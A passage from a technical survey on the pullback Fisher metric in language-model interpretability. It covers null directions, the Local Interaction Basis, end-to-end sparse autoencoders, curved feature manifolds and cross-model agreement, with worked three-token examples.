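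Benfenati and Marta prove that if the rank is constant, the quotient is a smooth space with as many dimensions as the set of outputs, and each class is a smooth connected surface. They show that the rank is constant when the activation functions are smooth and the weight matrices have full rank. The full-rank assumption is mild, because a random matrix almost always satisfies it.

This derivation works if each layer is no wider than the one before. It can fail if a layer widens the representation and the next one narrows it. For example, the network σ(h + 1) − σ(h − 1), where σ is the sigmoid function, has weight matrices of full rank, but its derivative is zero only at h = 0. The feed-forward part of a transformer block also widens and then narrows the representation, so constant rank needs checking in a transformer. *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III* (Benfenati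 and Marta, 2024) extends the framework to convolutional and residual networks, and to the activation function ReLU, whose derivative jumps at zero.

### Why exact null directions are rare

A classifier that sorts images of 784 pixels into ten classes has at least 775 null directions at every image, because its ten probabilities add up to one and so can vary in only nine independent ways. This argument does not apply to a language model. Zhang shows that the rank of G at the last layer is at most the number of coordinates or the vocabulary size minus one, whichever is smaller. For Llama-3-8B the smaller number is 4,096, the number of coordinates, so this limit does not force any direction to be null. Later layers only add to the residual stream, so the Jacobian from an earlier layer up to the final normalisation is the identity plus the derivatives of what they add, and it is singular only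 by coincidence.

The exceptions come from the architecture. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which, unlike RMSNorm, subtracts the mean of the coordinates. Every layer applies LayerNorm before using the residual stream, so adding the same number to all coordinates does not change the output. This direction is null at every input and for steps of any size. At the last layer, changing the activation's length also has no effect, or almost none, because the normalisation cancels it.

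Every other removal depends on a threshold below which an eigenvalue counts as zero, and the measured spectra have no obvious place to set one. The inverse-rank law that Picozzi measured leaves no gap between large and small eigenvalues. If all 768 eigenvalues of a metric followed it exactly, lowering the threshold from 1 percent of the largest eigenvalue to half a percent would double the number of directions kept, from 100 to 200. Each of the 668 directions below the first threshold would be negligible, but together they would hold 28 percent of the sum of the eigenvalues. The real share is smaller, because the later eigenvalues fall faster than the law predicts.

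Picozzi counts each direction as a fraction instead of using a sharp cutoff. The effective dimension is Σ μ_i/(μ_i + α), where μ_i are the eigenvalues and α is the damping. A direction counts as almost one if its eigenvalue is far above α, and as almost zero if it is far below. For the idealised spectrum, with α at 1 percent of the largest eigenvalue, the effective dimension is 216. A sharp threshold at the same level gave 100, so the number of directions that matter depends on the counting method.

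The same difficulty arises with weights. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024) examines how freely a network's weights can vary without changing its function by more than some tolerance. It describes the choice of tolerance as an open problem and suggests fitting it to the question, for example by using the variation between training runs. One example is the loss c²w² + w⁴, where w is a weight and c is very small. The second derivative at zero is tiny, so w looks almost free, but the quartic term limits how far w can move unless the tolerance is minute.

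The third axis of the curved three-token model, h₃, behaves similarly. For small steps t, the KL divergence is about 0.094t⁴ along h₃ and about 0.375t² along h₂. If we tolerate a divergence of 0.01, we can move 0.56 along h₃ and 0.16 along h₂, which is 3.5 times as far along h₃. If we tolerate only one millionth, we can move 35 times as far along h₃ as along h₂. The third axis therefore looks null only at tolerances far too small to matter in practice, and at 0.01 it is an ordinary direction with a somewhat weaker effect.

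### A threshold that survives a change of coordinates

When the coordinates change from h to Ah, G becomes A⁻ᵀGA⁻¹. Its rank stays the same, and A maps the old null directions to the new ones. The choice of coordinates therefore does not affect whether a direction is exactly null.

Rescaling an activation can change the eigenvalues, and therefore which directions a threshold removes. In the original three-token model at p = (½, ¼, ¼), the two nonzero eigenvalues are 0.854 and 0.146. Replacing h₂ by 10h₂ changes them to 0.253 and 0.005. A rule that drops every direction whose eigenvalue is below 10 percent of the largest keeps both directions before the change but only one after it, although the network computes the same function.

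Multiplying G by the covariance C of the activations over a body of text solves this problem, because C transforms in the opposite way to G. Under the change of coordinates A, C becomes ACAᵀ and CG becomes A(CG)A⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues as CG. These are also the eigenvalues of G in the whitened coordinates that Zhang recommends, where C is the identity. They can be computed from the symmetric matrix C^½GC^½.

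If an eigenvector v of CG is scaled so that vᵀC⁻¹v = 1, it is a displacement of one standard deviation in whitened coordinates. Its eigenvalue then equals its squared length under G, and half the eigenvalue is approximately the KL divergence that the displacement causes, so the threshold can be stated in nats. For example, if h₁ and h₂ are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, the eigenvalues of CG are 0.253 and 0.005 in both coordinate systems. A displacement of one standard deviation along the direction with the smaller eigenvalue then changes the prediction by about 0.0025 nats.

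The choice of texts still matters because C is an average over them. Suppose a coordinate is 5 in one text out of 10,000 and zero in the others, and a unit step along it has a squared length of 0.2 under G. Its variance is 0.0025. If it is uncorrelated with the other coordinates and G has no cross terms between it and them, its eigenvalue is 0.0005, and almost any threshold would remove it. But setting it to zero in the one text where it is active would change the prediction by about 2.5 nats. Invariance to coordinates does not prevent this error, so it is worth removing the discarded directions from the network and checking the largest changes in the prediction as well as the average.

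### The Local Interaction Basis

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made an early attempt to use such a threshold on whole networks. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) looked for a coordinate system in each layer that contains only features that affect later layers, and in which each feature interacts with few features of the next layer. Their method, LIB, has three steps.

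1. In each layer, subtract the mean activation, find the principal components (the uncorrelated directions of greatest variance), drop those with almost no variance, and whiten the rest.
2. Starting from the last layer and working backwards, compute the Jacobian of the next layer's features with respect to the whitened activation at every data point. Stack these Jacobians and find their right singular vectors, which order the directions by their average effect on the next layer.
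3. Rotate the activation to these directions, drop those with a singular value near zero, and multiply each of the others by its singular value.

The squared singular values are the eigenvalues of C^½MC^½, where M is the average of JᵀJ over the data and J is the Jacobian into the next layer's features. Like the eigenvalues of CG, they are therefore unaffected by linear changes of coordinates in the layer being analysed. LIB starts from Euclidean distance at the last layer instead of the softmax Fisher matrix. Averaging over the data also avoids the problem at h₃ = 0, because LIB drops a direction only if its effect is close to zero across the data, and in the curved model h₃ affects the output wherever it is nonzero.

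The first test used small transformers trained to add two numbers modulo 113. Across five training runs, the principal components of the middle layer included 14 features that varied with the input but seemed to have no effect on later layers, while LIB included only three. The networks perform the addition with waves of a few different frequencies, and LIB was no better overall than principal components at giving each frequency its own feature.

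LIB did better on small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. In all five training runs and at every layer, it needed fewer interactions between features than principal components did to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. It also isolated the difference between animals and vehicles in a single direction per layer, while principal components spread it over several. The last of these directions separated animals from vehicles almost as well as the whole network did, scoring 0.932 against 0.946 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Bushnaq and colleagues set the value along this direction to the average for the image's true category, animal or vehicle, accuracy on the ten classes rose from 47.6 to 54.6 percent. Some gain was to be expected, because this intervention gives the network part of the right answer, but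 the result does confirm that the later layers use the direction to tell animals from vehicles.

The method failed on language models. In GPT-2 Small, the first four directions tracked the position of the token in the text, and most of the others that Bushnaq and colleagues examined had no clear meaning. One direction had its highest values on the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and on surnames beginning with H, but this pattern did not explain its moderate values. Principal components gave similar results. With either set of directions, the researchers could remove 80 to 95 percent of the interactions before the loss rose by 0.1, and LIB's advantage was small and noisy. In TinyStories-1M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, LIB consistently needed fewer interactions in the attention and feed-forward layers, but its features were no easier to interpret.

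Bushnaq and colleagues suspect the cause was their assumption that a layer has no more features than coordinates. If only a few features are active at a time, a model can store more than that by giving them directions that are not orthogonal. No rotation can then separate all of them, however well the metric measures their effects. The result therefore counts against LIB's way of finding features more than against the comparison of G with C. As the next step, they proposed a version of LIB that allows more features than coordinates. Sparse autoencoders already allow this by learning a large dictionary of directions, and Bushnaq and colleagues found their features easier to interpret than LIB's. In 2026 Picozzi applied the pullback Fisher metric to dictionary learning.

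### Directions that only seem to be null

At the last layer, a direction can affect the logits even if its dot product with every unembedding row is zero. Moving along that direction can change the activation's length, and the final normalisation divides by that length. Checking only the dot products can therefore wrongly identify the direction as null.

Suppose a model with a three-token vocabulary has last activation x = (2, 0, 2), RMSNorm turns it into λ = √3x/‖x‖, and the unembedding rows are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). No row has a component along x₃, but raising x₃ from 2 to 4 still lowers the first logit from 1.22 to 0.77 and the probability of the first token from 0.63 to 0.52. The normalisation shrinks all the logits by the same factor, so their order doesn't change and only the model's confidence does.

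*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo et al., 2024) describes neurons that write mostly to directions that the unembedding matrix maps nearly to zero. These neurons regulate confidence by changing the length of the activation, which the normalisation divides by. Removing these directions on the assumption that they don't affect the output would disable this mechanism.

Including the normalisation in the Jacobian corrects the mistake at x₃ = 2. It does not help at x₃ = 0, where a small change in x₃ leaves the length of x unchanged to first order, so the direction has to be tested at other inputs or with larger steps. In GPT-2 Small, Bushnaq and colleagues split each LayerNorm into two steps and treated the variance it divides by as a separate feature that LIB does not rotate. They did this to keep their maps of interactions readable, because the variance depends on and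 affects every feature, but it also prevents LIB from dropping the variance.

A direction can also be null for the next token but important for a later one. After the name "Maria" at the start of a story, the next token may be a comma or a verb regardless of the name's gender, so a direction that stores the gender has almost no length under G at that position. Several sentences later, the model may use attention to retrieve the gender from the same activation and predict "he" or "she".

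Zhang measures the information surplus, which is how much information an activation contains about later tokens when the next token is already known. Methods that speed up text generation by drafting several tokens at once depend on this surplus. A positive surplus shows that the activation contains the information, but not that the model reads it from this activation at later positions, because the model can also recover it from the earlier text.

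The remedy is to extend the metric to the whole continuation. If J_s is the Jacobian of the final representation at position s with respect to the activation at position t, and H_s is the softmax Fisher matrix at position s, the extended metric is

G_all = E[Σ_{s≥t} J_sᵀH_sJ_s]

where the average runs over continuations sampled from the model. This formula follows from the chain rule for KL divergence, by which the divergence between two distributions over whole continuations is the sum of the average divergences at each position. A direction is null under G_all only if it is null at every later position of every continuation. LIB makes a similar allowance by summing its Jacobians over all pairs of positions.

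The extension makes no difference at the last layer because no attention layer follows it, so an activation there affects only the prediction at its own position. Even at that layer, a direction that does not change the next-token prediction may hold information that a drafting method needs.

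## How features look under an output-based metric

Researchers often describe activations in terms of features, which are properties such as "this text is in French" that a network represents, usually as directions. Replacing the Euclidean inner product with the pullback Fisher metric G changes the lengths of these directions and the angles between them, but leaves the activations themselves unchanged.

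### What changes and what stays the same

The three-token model at p = (½, ¼, ¼) shows each effect. Suppose its activations scatter around the starting point with uncorrelated coordinates and variances of 0.01 along h₁, 0.005 along h₂ and 0.1 along h₃.

| | Euclidean | Under G |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a step of 0.20 along h₁ | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Length of a step of 0.15 along h₂ | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Cosine between (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) | 0.71 | 0 |
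| Projection of (0, 1, 0) onto (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) |
| First principal component | (0, 0, 1) | (1, −1, 0) |
| Its share of the variance | 87% | 80% |

The neighbour reached by the step along h₂ is nearer to the starting activation in Euclidean distance, but the one reached by the step along h₁ is nearer under G. The directions (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) look similar in Euclidean geometry but are perpendicular under G, because the logit changes they cause are uncorrelated under the model's prediction. The choice of metric also matters when a researcher removes a feature by subtracting its component. Removing the h₁ component from a step along h₂ leaves the step unchanged in Euclidean geometry but turns it into (1, 1, 0) under G. The principal components under G are the eigenvectors of CG, where C is the covariance of the activations, so the null direction h₃ drops out even though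 it has most of the variance.

Changing the metric does not change the span of a set of vectors or the score that a linear probe gives an activation, so a probe can read the same features under any metric. A probe for h₃ works perfectly in this model even though h₃ has length zero under G, so being able to decode a feature is not evidence that it affects the output. The metric can still influence probing indirectly. A penalty on the size of the probe's weights depends on how size is measured, and many researchers keep only the leading principal components, which also depend on the metric, before fitting a probe. Here, keeping one Euclidean component would leave only h₃, from which no probe could recover h₁.

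### Dictionaries trained on Euclidean error

A sparse autoencoder represents each activation h as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes a list of non-negative codes a, one for each direction. Its decoder multiplies each direction by its code and adds the results to give a reconstruction ĥ. Standard training minimises the squared Euclidean error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the codes, which keeps most of them at zero.

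For a small error e = h − ĥ, the prediction changes by about ½eᵀGe, which can be unrelated to ‖e‖². If a dictionary for the three-token model may contain only one direction, minimizing Euclidean error selects h₃, which accounts for 87 percent of the variance. But the remaining error changes the prediction by 0.0031 nats on average, as much as replacing every activation with the mean. Selecting (1, −1, 0) instead reduces this to 0.0006 nats.

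Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, argue that real dictionaries waste capacity in this way. They trained autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small before layer 6, with 46,080 dictionary directions for 768 coordinates. Their end-to-end version replaces the activation with its reconstruction, runs the remaining layers with their weights frozen, and minimises the KL divergence between the new and original predictions. For small errors this loss is about ½eᵀGe, but it measures the actual change in the prediction, so it also works for large errors. Another version adds the squared Euclidean error at every later layer to the KL divergence. The table compares three autoencoders that raised the language model's loss by similar amounts.

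| Training loss | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in the language model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL divergence | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL divergence and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

With the same number of active features, both output-aware versions raised the loss less than 45 percent as much as the Euclidean version did. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but giving the Euclidean version a larger dictionary or twice as much data did not noticeably improve it. Braun and colleagues also found that the Euclidean autoencoder faithfully reconstructed a particular direction with little effect on the output, while the third version did not.

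This comparison favours the end-to-end autoencoders because it scores them on almost the same quantity they were trained to optimise. Braun and colleagues reply that optimising directly for the network's performance is legitimate, because a dictionary ought to explain that performance. A harder problem is that a reconstruction can lead to the right prediction by a different route through the later layers. The version trained on KL divergence alone had much larger errors than the Euclidean version at every later layer, though adding the later-layer term brought the errors in the last layers close to the Euclidean version's.

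Features were also more tightly clustered in the Euclidean dictionary, where the mean cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour was 0.166 higher than in the dictionary trained on KL divergence alone, and 0.04 higher than in the third version. Braun and colleagues take this as a sign that output-aware training splits features into near-copies less often. But these cosines are Euclidean, so two directions look distinct even if they differ only in components that don't affect the output, which makes them copies under G. A loss based on KL divergence barely constrains such components. The penalty on the codes discourages them, since a unit-length direction with an unused component needs a larger code to have the same effect. Recomputing the cosines under G would show how much of the difference remains.

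*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) cuts the cost by training on Euclidean error first and adding the KL divergence only for a short final stage. It keeps the Euclidean error in the loss throughout, because training on KL divergence alone makes reconstructions worse. If κ is the weight on the KL divergence, the combined loss for small errors is proportional to

eᵀ(G + (2/κ)I)e

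which is the squared length of the error under the damped metric. The method resets κ for each batch so that the two terms are equal. The damping is then the average of eᵀGe divided by the average of eᵀe, so it adapts to how sensitive the output is to the current errors.

### Correcting for the codes instead of the output

Picozzi lists dictionary learning among the tasks that an output-based correction improves, but that experiment uses E[aaᵀ], the average outer product of the codes with themselves, instead of G. The method multiplies the decoder's gradient by (E[aaᵀ] + εI)⁻¹, where ε is a small constant. E[aaᵀ] describes how often and how strongly features are active, and contains no information about the language model's output.

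*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) helps explain why the correction works. Under ordinary gradient descent, the decoder learns a feature at a rate proportional to how often it is active. If the frequencies of 1,000 features fall in inverse proportion to their rank, the rarest takes 1,000 times as long to learn as the most common. Multiplying by the inverse of E[aaᵀ] makes the rates equal.

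Picozzi tested the correction by adding known directions to real activations from Pythia-410M, at half the strength of the background, and checking whether an autoencoder recovered them. These averages are from three pairs of training runs.

| | Ordinary gradient | Corrected gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between planted and matched learned directions | 0.167 | 0.480 |
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.535 | 0.622 |
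| Share of features ever active | 21.8% | 62.3% |

The uncorrected dictionary recovered very little. In 1,024 dimensions, the closest of 10,000 random directions to a given feature would have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.13 with it. Much of the improvement probably comes from making use of previously unused features, as expected from the theory about rare features.

An output-based metric G would act on the other side of the decoder from Picozzi's correction. With codes held fixed, the gradient of eᵀGe with respect to the decoder has G on the left, where it weights the coordinates of the activation, and E[aaᵀ] on the right, where it weights the features. Picozzi's correction changes how fast the decoder approaches its best value, while putting G into the loss changes the autoencoder's objective. But if G were the same invertible matrix at every input, the best decoder for a given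 set of codes would not depend on it. G would affect only which codes the encoder should choose, and so which features the dictionary devotes its capacity to.

Picozzi proposes future work on weighting dictionaries by the local metric G, and a test on an existing autoencoder suggests that the weights would be accurate. In each of 303 interventions on Pythia-410M, Picozzi set one active feature to zero and measured the resulting KL divergence. The prediction ½ΔhᵀGΔh, where Δh is the change in the activation, had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured value. The feature's activation strength had a correlation of 0.896, so strongly active features usually have larger effects, but the prediction using G also accounts for the exceptions.

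Measures of a feature's effect on particular tokens are still needed alongside G. Attribution patching, which multiplies a feature's activation by a gradient, had a correlation of 0.987 with the size of that effect, compared with 0.525 for the squared effect divided by the Fisher cost. The second measure was much better at predicting how much of the total change in probability fell on the chosen tokens (0.935, against 0.506 for attribution patching).

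### Perturbing activations along feature directions

If output-aware training finds the directions that matter most, a step along one of them should change the prediction more than an equal step along a feature from a Euclidean dictionary. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) tested this at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. The experiment added steps of up to 101 units to the activations of about 2 million tokens and averaged the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions. Two activations at that layer are about 82 units apart on average.

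They first had to decide what to compare the features with. Earlier studies had used isotropic random directions, which are equally likely to point anywhere. Compared with these, even an autoencoder's reconstruction errors had such a large effect that the researcher Wes Gurnee called them pathological. But real activations vary far more along some directions than others. Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had tried to allow for this by generating random activations with the mean and covariance of real ones and stepping from the original activation towards them. Such a step also subtracts part of the original activation, and that subtraction itself has a large effect.

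Lee and Heimersheim removed this flaw by using the difference between two random activations, neither of which was the original. Differences between two real activations gave almost the same results. Compared with this new baseline, the reconstruction errors were no longer unusually harmful, although the results varied between layers.

For small steps, the average squared length under G, relative to ordinary squared length, is tr(G)/d for isotropic random directions and about tr(CG)/tr(C) for the new baseline, where d is the number of coordinates and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The new baseline had clearly larger effects than isotropic directions, which suggests that the directions along which GPT-2's activations vary most also tend to affect its output more. The three-token example above is the reverse case, since most of its variance lies along a null direction.

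All the autoencoder features had larger effects than isotropic directions, but not always larger than the new baseline. Dictionaries with fewer active features per token had features with larger effects. End-to-end training did not make the effects larger. Among three autoencoders with about 30 active features per token, the one trained on KL divergence alone had the features with the smallest effects. Features from the version with the later-layer term had smaller effects than those from the Euclidean autoencoder for short steps, and the difference shrank for longer steps.

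Lee and Heimersheim suspect that end-to-end features are weaker because they are more isotropic and therefore less aligned with the directions in which activations vary. In a longer write-up, signed as Daniel (2024), Lee suggests that end-to-end autoencoders may lower the KL divergence by using parts of the space outside the range of typical activations. Their reconstruction errors fit this suggestion. Moving along the direction of an error has little effect on the output up to about 50 units, and then the divergence rises steeply. Training seems to have found errors that have little effect at their actual size but would have a large effect if they were big enough.

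The result is evidence against the simple idea that output-aware training makes every direction more influential, but it does not show that the features matter less where the network uses them. Lee and Heimersheim stepped along features that were inactive in the text, while end-to-end training adjusts a feature only where it is active, and G differs between inputs. Fixed-length steps also don't account for how large a feature's codes usually are. Measuring ½ΔhᵀGΔh for features at their actual strength, as Picozzi did, would test their importance better, but no one seems to have compared the two kinds of dictionary this way.

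Another limitation is that a dictionary treats an activation as a collection of separate directions. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from dictionary features and found that GPT-2 responded to them differently than to real ones. Reproducing statistical and geometric relations between the features reduced the difference but did not remove it.

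### Features that form curves

Some concepts have an arrangement that separate directions do not capture. The days of the week, for example, form a loop. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared such arrangements in activations and outputs. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and similar tasks for months, letters and ages. For each answer, they averaged the layer-28 activations over all prompts with that answer. They then fitted a smooth curve through these averages in the space of the first 64 principal components.

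A second curve, the behaviour curve, comes from the model's predictions. Each prediction is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer and one for everything else. Taking the square roots of these probabilities makes straight-line distance equivalent to Hellinger distance, which is closely related to the Fisher–Rao distance. The first two columns of figures in the table give the correlation between distances along the behaviour curve and two kinds of distance between activations.

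| Task | Correlation, along the activation curve | Correlation, straight line | R² of path optimised for behaviour | R² of straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The correlations along the curves are less surprising than they look. For letters and ages, both curves were drawn through the averages in the known order of the answers, so distance along either curve grows with the number of steps between two answers. If 91 ages had independent random spacings on the two curves, each between half and one and a half times the average, the correlation would still be about 0.99. The measured values therefore mainly show that neither curve has very uneven spacing.

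The straight-line comparison is also uneven because it uses endpoint distances in one space and path lengths in the other. Endpoint distances between outputs would have a similar problem. If the model is confident, its prediction for age 20 has almost no overlap with its prediction for 40 or for 80, so both pairs are close to the maximum distance apart. To recover an order like this, an output-based metric has to add up short steps along a path through the predictions in between.

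Interventions provide stronger evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the activation curve or along a straight line. Along the curve, probability passed through the answers in order, for instance from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it tended to jump between distant answers, and sometimes unrelated tokens became more likely than any single answer. On average, predictions along the curve stayed 2.8 times closer to the behaviour curve. However, some of this advantage may come from keeping part of the prompt's own activation, since steering along the curve changed only the 64 leading components, while straight-line steering replaced the whole activation.

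They then ran the test in reverse, starting from a path along the behaviour curve and searching for activations that would produce those predictions. The search did not use the location of the activation curve. The last two columns of the table show how well the optimised paths, and straight ones, match the activation curve, where 1 is a perfect match. The optimised paths bend towards the curve in every task, but less for ages.

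Part of this agreement comes from the experiment's design. The search could move only within 32 principal components of the task's activations, so it could not reach directions that these activations barely use. For three of the four tasks, it also penalised activations of unusual length. The R² doesn't measure departures outside the few dimensions that the activation curve occupies. The weekday search had no length penalty and still reached an R² of 0.77, so the penalty can't explain all of the agreement.

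Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that a metric fitted to activation data and one pulled back from behaviour lead to approximately the same paths. They define the data-based metric as

(αρ(h) + β)⁻¹I

where ρ(h) is the density of natural activations near h, and α and β are positive constants. Distances are short where activations are common and long where they are rare, so the shortest paths follow the data. This would be useful, because fitting a density needs no Jacobians.

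But agreement about paths is a much weaker condition than agreement about the metric. The data-based metric is a multiple of the identity at every point, so all its angles are Euclidean, while G in GPT-2 Small is far from a multiple of the identity. Moving off the data along a null direction also adds length under the data-based metric but not under G. A metric fitted to activations may therefore be a reasonable guide for moving between two known states, such as two weekdays, but it can't replace G for comparing the directions of two features or ranking their effects. The experiments also fitted and optimised curves directly, without computing shortest paths under either metric, and they tested only concepts that the model's next word expresses directly.

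Results with two-dimensional concepts make the agreement somewhat more convincing, since a surface can be distorted in more ways than a curve. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and showed the model random walks over it. Distances along the fitted activation and behaviour surfaces had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. On a 9 × 9 cylinder, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.81.

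Curved concepts also differ from pairs such as country and capital in the output space. In Pythia-410M, Picozzi found that changes in probability for different pairs in the same relation had a mean cosine of 0.49, against 0.33 for a shuffled control. For cyclic concepts, the mean cosine was zero. Going from Monday to Tuesday is the same kind of step as going from Thursday to Friday, but the two steps point in different directions around the loop.

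### Agreement between models

Distances between outputs can be used to compare models whose activations have different numbers of coordinates. Picozzi compared ten language models on 200 sentence beginnings from Wikipedia. The mean rank correlation was 0.88 for Fisher–Rao distances between predictions, 0.62 for cosine distances between mid-layer activations, and 0.61 for last-layer activations.

The last-layer figure is the most informative about metrics because a model's final representation and its unembedding matrix completely determine its prediction. Models still agree much less about distances between final representations than about distances between predictions, so much of the disagreement must come from how the distances are measured. Most of the improvement comes from comparing outputs instead of representations, and little comes from the Fisher–Rao metric itself. Agreement was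 0.952 with Fisher–Rao, 0.935 with total variation (half the sum of absolute differences in probability) and 0.892 with the Euclidean distance between probabilities.

In one sense, all the agreement follows from the models' predictions, because the distances are computed from nothing else. Two models with identical predictions would have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever happened inside them. Picozzi proves a version for imperfect models. Let d_A and d_B be the distances that models A and B assign to the same pair of texts, measured between square roots of probabilities. If their average KL divergences from the true distribution of the language are ε_A and ε_B, then

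E[(d_A − d_B)²] ≤ 4(ε_A + ε_B)

As both models improve, their distances must converge, but the bound is too loose to explain the measured agreement. Even when each model's divergence is only 0.1 nats, the bound allows a typical difference of 0.89 between distances that cannot exceed 1.41.

Real models give noticeably different predictions for the same text. They still rank pairs of texts similarly because these differences are mostly unrelated to what distinguishes one text from another, so they largely cancel in the distances between texts. Picozzi found that the difference between two well-trained models' predictions for one text had a typical cosine of only about 0.03 with their predictions for other texts.

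The agreement between models rises as their predictions become more alike. Between Pythia-70M and Pythia-6.9B, the median KL divergence was 1.07 nats and the rank correlation was 0.78. Between Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B, they were 0.23 nats and 0.93. Controlling for the predictions of a model based on short word sequences left at least 98 percent of the agreement, so simple word statistics do not account for the shared structure.

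Picozzi also trained small networks of three architectures on pairs of artificial languages. Changing the language changed the output distances almost exactly as the languages' true probabilities implied, while changing the architecture had almost no effect. Picozzi included only networks that predicted their language accurately, so the theorem already made a large difference between architectures unlikely.

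Comparing the matrices H comes closer to testing whether models share more than their predictions. H depends on the unembedding rows as well as the probabilities, and each of its eigenvectors corresponds to a pattern of changes in word probabilities. For the six leading patterns, the overlap between models from different families was 0.698, where 1 means that the two sets of patterns span the same space. Picozzi then randomised the direction of each word's contribution but kept its size, which depends largely on the word's probability. The overlap was still 0.636, which left only 0.063, about 9 percent of the original overlap, as evidence of a shared geometry beyond the similar predictions.

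## Whether the metric holds at other inputs and for larger steps

The pullback Fisher metric G describes how the prediction responds to small changes around one activation in one text. Researchers often want to use it more widely, for instance to compare two features across many prompts or to steer a model with large changes to its activations. But G may differ at another input, and even at the same input it may not predict the KL divergence for large steps.

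Both problems appear in the three-token model. At λ = (6, 0), the first token has probability 0.995, and a unit step along h₁ has a squared length of 0.0049. At λ = (ln 2, 0), where p = (½, ¼, ¼), the same step has a squared length of 0.25, about 51 times as much. If we use G measured at (6, 0) to predict the KL divergence from moving to (ln 2, 0), we get 0.069 nats, but the true value is 0.662 nats.

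### Why G changes between inputs

G = JᵀHJ can change through either factor. H is the covariance of the unembedding rows under the current probabilities, so it changes whenever the prediction does. In the three-token model J is constant, and the whole 51-fold difference comes from H. The same is true in a real network if we take λ itself as the activation, since Mabrok's formula for the metric there depends on the input only through the probabilities. (The fixed metric Cov(γ) removes this dependence by using the Fisher matrix of a uniform prediction everywhere.)

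Inputs with similar predictions have similar H. Picozzi proves that when the prediction changes from p to q, H changes by at most 6R²‖√p − √q‖, where R is the radius of the smallest ball containing all the unembedding rows. The bound is loose. In the three-token model, when the prediction changes from p = (½, ¼, ¼) to q = (0.66, 0.01, 0.33), the bound is 1.26 but H changes by 0.24.

J has no such guarantee, because several parts of a transformer can change it without changing the prediction. Attention in the later layers compares queries computed from h with keys computed from the other tokens, so the same h generally has different Jacobians in different prompts. The slopes of the feed-forward layers change as their units switch on and off. Normalisation divides by the activation's length, so doubling an activation at the last layer halves J and divides G by four but leaves λ unchanged.

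The curved version of the three-token model, with λ₂ = 2h₂ + h₃², shows that the metric can change through J alone. The activations (ln 2, 0, 0) and (ln 2, −½, 1) both give λ = (ln 2, 0), so they have the same prediction and the same H. But h₃ is a null direction at the first activation, while at the second a unit step along h₃ has a squared length of 0.75, the same as a unit step along h₂.

Wang and colleagues measured a wide spread of effective ranks at layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, which suggests that G varies considerably between inputs. However, the effective rank does not show which directions G gives the most weight to, and no one seems to have published a direct comparison of G between prompts.

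### Testing G at a second input

One way to compare G at inputs A and B is to take its k leading eigenvectors at each input and measure how much the two subspaces they span overlap. If the columns of U_A and U_B are these eigenvectors, the overlap is ‖U_AᵀU_B‖²/k, where ‖U_AᵀU_B‖² is the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and averages k/d for random ones in d dimensions. It depends on the coordinates used for the activations, so whitening them first is safer.

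The overlap also depends on k, and the measured spectra have no gap at which to set it. A more informative measure is the share of the trace of G_B (the sum of its eigenvalues) that lies in A's subspace, compared with the share in B's own. For the input A with p = (½, ¼, ¼) and the input B with p = (0.66, 0.01, 0.33), A's leading direction accounts for 29 percent of the trace of G_B, and B's accounts for 85 percent.

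A more practical test applies one input's metric at the other. Suppose we convert a probe q into a displacement using G_A and then add the displacement at B. Wang and colleagues derive the cost of converting with any wrong metric M, and setting M = G_A gives

R = (qᵀG_A⁻¹G_BG_A⁻¹q)(qᵀG_B⁻¹q) / (qᵀG_A⁻¹q)²

R is the predicted KL divergence at B divided by the smallest predicted KL divergence there for any displacement that changes the probe's score by the same amount. It is 1 only if the two metrics give parallel displacements.

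In the three-token model, R is exactly 1 for a probe that reads h₁, because the first and third tokens have the same relative probability at both inputs. For a probe that reads h₂, R is 6.1 when A's metric is used at B and 1.4 when B's metric is used at A. A metric can therefore transfer perfectly for one concept and badly for another between the same two inputs, and measuring the overlap between subspaces would not detect this difference. In a real network G is nearly singular, so the formula needs damping, and R should use the same damping at both inputs.

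All these quantities come from small-step approximations, so the last part of the test is to run the model at B with displacements of increasing size and plot the measured KL divergence against the values that G_A and G_B predict. If G_B is accurate and G_A is not, the metric has changed between inputs. If both become inaccurate as the step grows, the step is too large for the approximation.

### Averaging over inputs

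The averaged metric Ḡ is the mean of G over a set of inputs. If we add the same small displacement δ at every input, the mean KL divergence is ½δᵀḠδ.

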